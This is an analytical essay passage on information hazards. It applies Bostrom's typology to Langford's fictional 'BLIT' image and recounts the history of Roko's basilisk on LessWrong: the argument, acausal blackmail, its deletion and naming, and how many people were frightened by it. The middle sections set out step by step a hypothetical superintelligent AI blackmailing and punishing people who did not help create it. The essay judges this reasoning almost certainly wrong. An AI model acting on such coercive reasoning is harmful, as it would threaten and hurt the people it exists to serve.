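Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a stencil isn't a claim, so it can't be true or false. On a strict reading, the definition excludes the Parrot itself, though it would include truths about it, such as the fact that this pattern kills.

Bostrom's examples suggest a looser reading of his definition. He includes advertising jingles that people can't get out of their heads and flickering lights that trigger seizures, neither of which asserts anything. He seems to have specified "true" mainly to exclude misinformation, and a wordless pattern isn't misinformation. His exclusion of orders doesn't obviously rule out the Parrot either, because even if the image contains a program, which is one theory in "BLIT", the victims don't decide to obey it. So the Parrot probably qualifies, though it fits awkwardly. Someone starting from Langford's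 stories would have had little reason to require truth, which is one more sign that Bostrom didn't start from them.

If the Parrot does qualify, the stencil is a data hazard, because the harm depends on its exact shape. Its effect on a passer-by falls into Bostrom's neuropsychological class, which covers harms that arise from the particular structure of the human brain. Berryman's Gödelian theory fits this class awkwardly, because an idealised mind would have a fatal input too, and the quirks of the human brain would only determine which picture was fatal to people. The chemical theory fits better. Bostrom has another class for inputs that disrupt information systems, which would suit a brain that crashes like a computer, but he limits it to non-human systems.

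In Robbo's hands the stencil is also what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, meaning that information makes an enemy stronger.

Berryman's method is an idea hazard in outline and becomes a data hazard once somebody has the working algorithms. In the FAQ, he and Turner describe it in a 2001 paper in *Nature*. The authorities later suppressed the paper, but researchers elsewhere had already taken up his speculations. Classified by its effect, the method is mainly a development hazard, because the danger comes from progress in a field and doesn't require an enemy. Reading about the method is harmless, as it is for the newsgroup's regulars who summarise Berryman's popular article.

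The news that such images exist is an idea hazard even without a picture or a method, because a would-be attacker can learn from it that the search can succeed. Once everybody has heard the news, repeating it is at most an attention hazard. The news could also frighten people, which Bostrom would call a psychological reaction hazard.

### Harm to the receiver and harm to others

Bostrom's definition covers information that may cause harm itself and information that may enable someone to cause harm, and the two call for different precautions. A pathogen's genetic sequence is of the second kind, because someone could misuse it but reading it doesn't make anyone ill. The people who would misuse it want to read it, so labelling it "dangerous" would only help them find it. Protection has to come from controlling who gets the details, or from defences against the pathogen itself.

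An honest warning is much more useful when information harms the person who receives it, because most people want to avoid being hurt. In the FAQ, the newsgroup has a quieter companion group that carries only urgent warnings and identifications of new basilisks. The Parrot calls for both kinds of precaution, since Robbo wants a copy and the people on his chosen street don't want to see one. Warnings help less against blackmail. Learning of the threat harms the target only because someone else can exploit her knowledge of it, and a detailed warning might tell her what she is better off not knowing.

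On LessWrong, "infohazard" covers both harm to people who learn the information and harm to others. Bloom and Alex_Altair define it as true information that could harm people, or other sentient beings, if known. Their examples include a formula for easily producing cold fusion in a garage, which would mainly endanger other people, and an idea that causes great mental harm. LessWrong's definition of "basilisk" is narrower in that it covers only the danger to people who hear the information. But it doesn't require the information to be true, so a bad argument that distressed its readers could be a basilisk without being an infohazard in Bostrom's sense.

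Not everyone uses the words this way. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a recent attack on the idea that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, uses "the Basilisk", capitalized, only for Roko's argument, and "information hazards" for the material that LessWrong had a policy against spreading. The SF Encyclopedia entry, which Langford updated in March 2025, still uses "basilisk" for weapons in fiction and does not mention Roko.

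## Why was Roko's argument called a basilisk, and does the name fit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had proposed that a safe superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This means roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. On 23 July 2010 Roko, then a respected contributor to the forum, published a post attacking the proposal. He argued that even a well-meaning AI of this kind might have a reason to punish some of the people who had hoped for it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

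1. People eventually build a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity.
2. Until then people keep dying whom it could have saved, so it would prefer that earlier generations had given more money to the cause.
3. Some of them would have given more if they had expected to suffer for holding back.
4. The AI can't send a threat into the past, but people who think hard enough about its motives can predict one.
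5. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment, especially on people who had thought of this argument, since they were the ones it could influence.

The last step made the post seem dangerous to read. If the victims had already died, the AI could punish simulated copies of them, which would worry only someone who regards a copy's suffering as their own.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. He wasn't trying to raise money, but he suggested a cheap way out for people who were already worried. They could buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings. On the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of them would win and donate the money. When another user asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

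### Would the AI have any reason to carry out the threat?

Most readers objected to step 5. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change whether they donated, so it would only waste resources.

Roko's answer depends on a dispute about rational choice. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular among specialists, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, the copy will do whatever you do, so you are choosing between $10 and $1. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which players who know enough about each other's reasoning can cooperate.

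The same reasoning seems to allow a kind of threat called acausal blackmail. LessWrong's page on the argument gives an example in which Alice lives before Bob and knows exactly what program he will run. The program does things she likes if she left Bob a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't bother to punish her, and Alice could see that by reading the program. But if he treats his choice as linked to her prediction of it, he might follow through, which gives Alice a reason to pay someone who doesn't exist yet.

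So the objection doesn't work against every possible agent. But the reply only helps Roko if people are in Alice's position, and they don't seem to be. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose. The AI would also do best if people believed in the punishment but it never had to use resources to carry it out, so Alice would need very detailed knowledge to be sure Bob wasn't bluffing. And if she never gives in to blackmail, he gains nothing by threatening her. Nobody has proved that timeless decision theory or its successors always support such a refusal, or shown that they support giving in.

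Yudkowsky also pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and by 2020 Roko had come to accept a similar objection. One later defender of the argument on LessWrong replied that the possibilities don't cancel out, because an AI that punishes people for not helping seems likelier than one that punishes them for obeying the first. That may be true, but the threat requires knowing what either AI would do, and guessing that one is somewhat likelier than the other doesn't provide that knowledge.

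### The deletion

Yudkowsky replied to Roko with an angry comment, partly in capitals, calling him an idiot. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He wrote that he was banning the post because it could give people nightmares and give future superintelligences a reason to carry out blackmail. He doubted, though, that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew the necessary details.

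According to RationalWiki, a sceptical website that has often criticised LessWrong, the post and the whole discussion were gone within four hours. In a second comment Yudkowsky said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He hoped everything in the post was false, but thought the damage was reason enough to remove it even if so.

Roko deleted all his other contributions and left. When he came back briefly in December, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the chance that they would harm him at about 1 in 500, which is low but far too high for someone who thought the argument was a joke.

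The ban also led one user to attempt blackmail. The user threatened to very slightly raise the risk of a global catastrophe each time the moderators censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of encouraging some harmful regulation. Yudkowsky didn't give in, and he advised responding the same way to blackmail by a superintelligence.

### Who named it?

Roko doesn't appear to have used the word "basilisk" in his post. RationalWiki says that a user called jimrandomh noted in a comment on the post that it resembled the image in "BLIT". If so, somebody made the connection with Langford within hours, but the claim rests on RationalWiki's account alone.

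There is better evidence that the connection was familiar on the forum. In an early argument about the deletion, another user thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to remove the post, but added that a real "Langford Basilisk" would be a different matter. The user's example was "a joke that made you die laughing", which is Monty Python's weapon. So at least one reader was already applying Langford's term to something made of words.

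RationalWiki reports that people commonly called the post "the Forbidden Post" in the following months. By mid-December 2010, they were also using the name "the Basilisk". One user drafted a notice telling newcomers that only one topic was banned and that the moderators "consider it a Basilisk". The ban probably helped the word spread, because people who wanted to complain about the censorship needed a name for the subject that didn't reveal what it was.

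The full name, "Roko's basilisk", came slightly later. RationalWiki credits it to a user called cousin_it, who used it in a comment of 13 February 2011 on a draft book chapter about ethics and superintelligence. This may only be the earliest surviving example, since moderators were still removing discussions of the topic. Either way, cousin_it was adding Roko's name to "basilisk", a noun others had been using for at least two months. The phrase didn't become a popular Google search until late 2012.

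Yudkowsky disliked the name. In an uncensored Reddit discussion about two and a half years after the original post, he tried to replace it with an obscene one, but the new name didn't catch on.

The word "basilisk" very probably came to the forum from Langford, but it isn't certain who first applied it to Roko's argument. It may have been jimrandomh, if RationalWiki is right, or someone whose comment has disappeared.

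### Yudkowsky's appeal to "BLIT"

In a later explanation on Reddit, which LessWrong's page reproduces, Yudkowsky said he had been foolish to yell at Roko. He denied ever believing that an AI built to follow humanity's considered wishes would torture people. He feared that somebody might fix the argument so that it worked. He saw no possible benefit in exposing people to such ideas, so he didn't think he needed to work out how likely they were to be true. Roko, who did think the idea might work, had posted it on the public internet.

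Yudkowsky supported this with Langford's story. In his retelling, people like internet trolls spray a mind-erasing image on walls for fun, and the good guys try to remove it. A computer guides the sprayers so they never learn what the image looks like. He concluded, "Painting Basilisks on walls is a crap thing to do".

Most of these details are wrong. Robbo is a terrorist who picks his targets, not someone who attacks strangers at random for amusement. He uses a stencil and goggles, with no computer guidance. The Parrot kills people, and "mind-erasing" sounds more like the phrase in Egan's *Permutation City*. The story also isn't about good people cleaning walls.

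The mistakes about the plot don't ruin the moral point. Someone who believes that a picture kills and still paints it in the street is doing wrong, even if the picture turns out to be harmless. Roko's case is less clear, because he thought he had found a serious flaw in a design that people at the Singularity Institute, where he was an intern, hoped to build. If he was right, they needed to know. He could have told them privately, as someone who finds a security hole might, but it isn't true that the post had no possible benefit even "by his own lights".

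Yudkowsky's later account also leaves out part of what he said in 2010. His first comment is about blackmail in general, so it is compatible with the fear of an unknown variant. But in both comments he also gave readers' distress as a reason, and that harm doesn't depend on whether any version of the argument works. It was probably his best reason for acting quickly, though it might not have counted under the forum's written rules. In the discussion *meta deletion policy*, a user noticed that the clause on information hazards expressly excluded "mental health reasons", and so didn't seem to cover the one topic that moderators were known to be deleting.

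### Did the ban spread the idea?

The moderators kept the ban for more than five years, until October 2015. Critics and LessWrong's own page agree that the ban backfired, as Bostrom had warned clumsy suppression could. "Roko's Rule", a forum joke from December 2010, was that at least once every three months somebody would propose hiding the Basilisk and so introduce it to new readers.

According to RationalWiki, LessWrong users regularly posted strange extrapolations of the forum's favourite ideas, and other users nearly always voted them down and ignored them. Roko's title and jargon would have put off most outsiders, so far fewer people would probably have heard of the argument if Yudkowsky had left it alone. Instead, it reached *Slate* magazine in July 2014 and the webcomic xkcd that November. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one user suggested publishing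 a page on what members actually thought, and noted that RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results.

Because LessWrong's members couldn't discuss the argument, outsiders had to reconstruct it, and many got it backwards. They described it as a reason to donate to AI research, when Roko had meant it as a reason not to build the AI.

The ban may also have made things worse for frightened readers. RationalWiki says the censored discussions consisted mostly of counterarguments, so anyone who had already absorbed the idea lost access to the best reasons for dismissing it. Some of these people wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, which is why the site wrote an article about it. Destroying every copy of the Parrot would protect everyone who hadn't seen it, and those who had would be past help, but explaining what was wrong with Roko's argument could still help people who had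 read it.

One well-known failure doesn't prove that suppression usually fails, because when a moderator removes something and nobody notices, there is no scandal to study.

### How many people believed it?

Far fewer people took Roko's argument seriously than the story's fame suggests. LessWrong's page says that commenters broadly rejected his reasoning, and that outside reports of widespread belief cited no evidence except the moderation. But RationalWiki says that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Both accounts could be true if most people dismissed the argument and a few were badly frightened.

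The reports of distress have grown in the retelling. Roko's post mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had already had terrible nightmares about such an AI, so the post can't have caused them. Yudkowsky then referred to damage to "at least some readers". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats *Slate*'s stronger claim that, according to Yudkowsky, the idea had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Neither of the comments Yudkowsky wrote when he removed the post mentions a breakdown.

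The only figures come from a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, which asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community. The question also covers anything from a moment's unease to months of dread, and someone can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it. Still, about a fifth of the respondents reported some anxiety, which is evidence against the idea that nobody was affected.

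### Does the name fit?

The name is a poor description of how the harm happens. The Parrot acts immediately on the brain of anyone who sees it, whatever they believe. Roko's argument means nothing to someone who can't read or follow it. Even for someone who follows every step, the punishment would come from a separate agent that might never exist and would have to decide to inflict it.

In Bostrom's scheme, the Parrot is a neuropsychological hazard. Roko's argument, if it worked, would be closer to a commitment hazard, like a blackmailer's message. The main difference is that Roko's target has to work out the threat herself. If the argument is wrong, as it almost certainly is, it poses no such hazard, and the real harm is the distress it caused. That resembles Bostrom's psychological reaction hazard, except that the information isn't true.

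People on the forum drew much the same distinction in December 2010. They used "pseudo-basilisk" for an idea that frightens people but doesn't expose them to any further danger. One critic of the ban argued that Roko's post was only a pseudo-basilisk.

The distress itself is slightly more like the effect of Langford's image. RationalWiki describes people who became severely distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly, so it seems the argument could sometimes cause harm without being believed. But most readers felt nothing, and those who suffered had usually spent a long time with LessWrong's ideas. In that respect they were less like Robbo's victims than like people with photosensitive epilepsy, who react to something that leaves nearly everyone else unharmed.

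The Destroyer sequence in Anthony's *Macroscope*, which is older than "BLIT", is a closer match for Roko's argument. It harms only people intelligent enough to understand it, and Yudkowsky similarly implied that Roko was intelligent when he complained that a person has to be "really clever" to think of something truly dangerous. But the Destroyer still does its damage directly, while the harm in Roko's argument depends on a third party that might change its mind.

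The name suits the social situation much better. Nobody in "BLIT" can safely examine the evidence, and the ban on LessWrong similarly kept people from openly discussing whether the idea was dangerous enough to justify banning it. But the image itself prevents inspection in the story, whereas moderators did so on LessWrong. Outsiders who did examine the argument usually ridiculed it.

Religion may be an even better comparison. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats thought experiments like Roko's as "implicit religion", meaning secular beliefs and practices that serve some of the functions of a faith. Her title alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as believers because the possible rewards and punishments after death are so large. Roko made the same comparison in 2020. The usual objection to the wager is that there might be a different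 god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, and this objection applies equally well to AIs.

RationalWiki compares the danger of merely hearing Roko's argument to a problem in theology. Many Christian and Muslim theologians have held that people who never hear of the true religion may be saved, or get another chance, while those who hear of it and reject it go to hell. On that view, a missionary can leave some listeners worse off than if they had never heard his message. A believer can reply that the message also offers salvation, but Roko's argument offered little besides escape from the punishment.

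The name began as a label for the argument, but by 2014 *Slate* was using it for the AI itself, writing about what would happen if "Roko's Basilisk" saw that its blackmail was working. This basilisk has more in common with the reptile of myth than with Langford's pictures, because it has to notice its victims.
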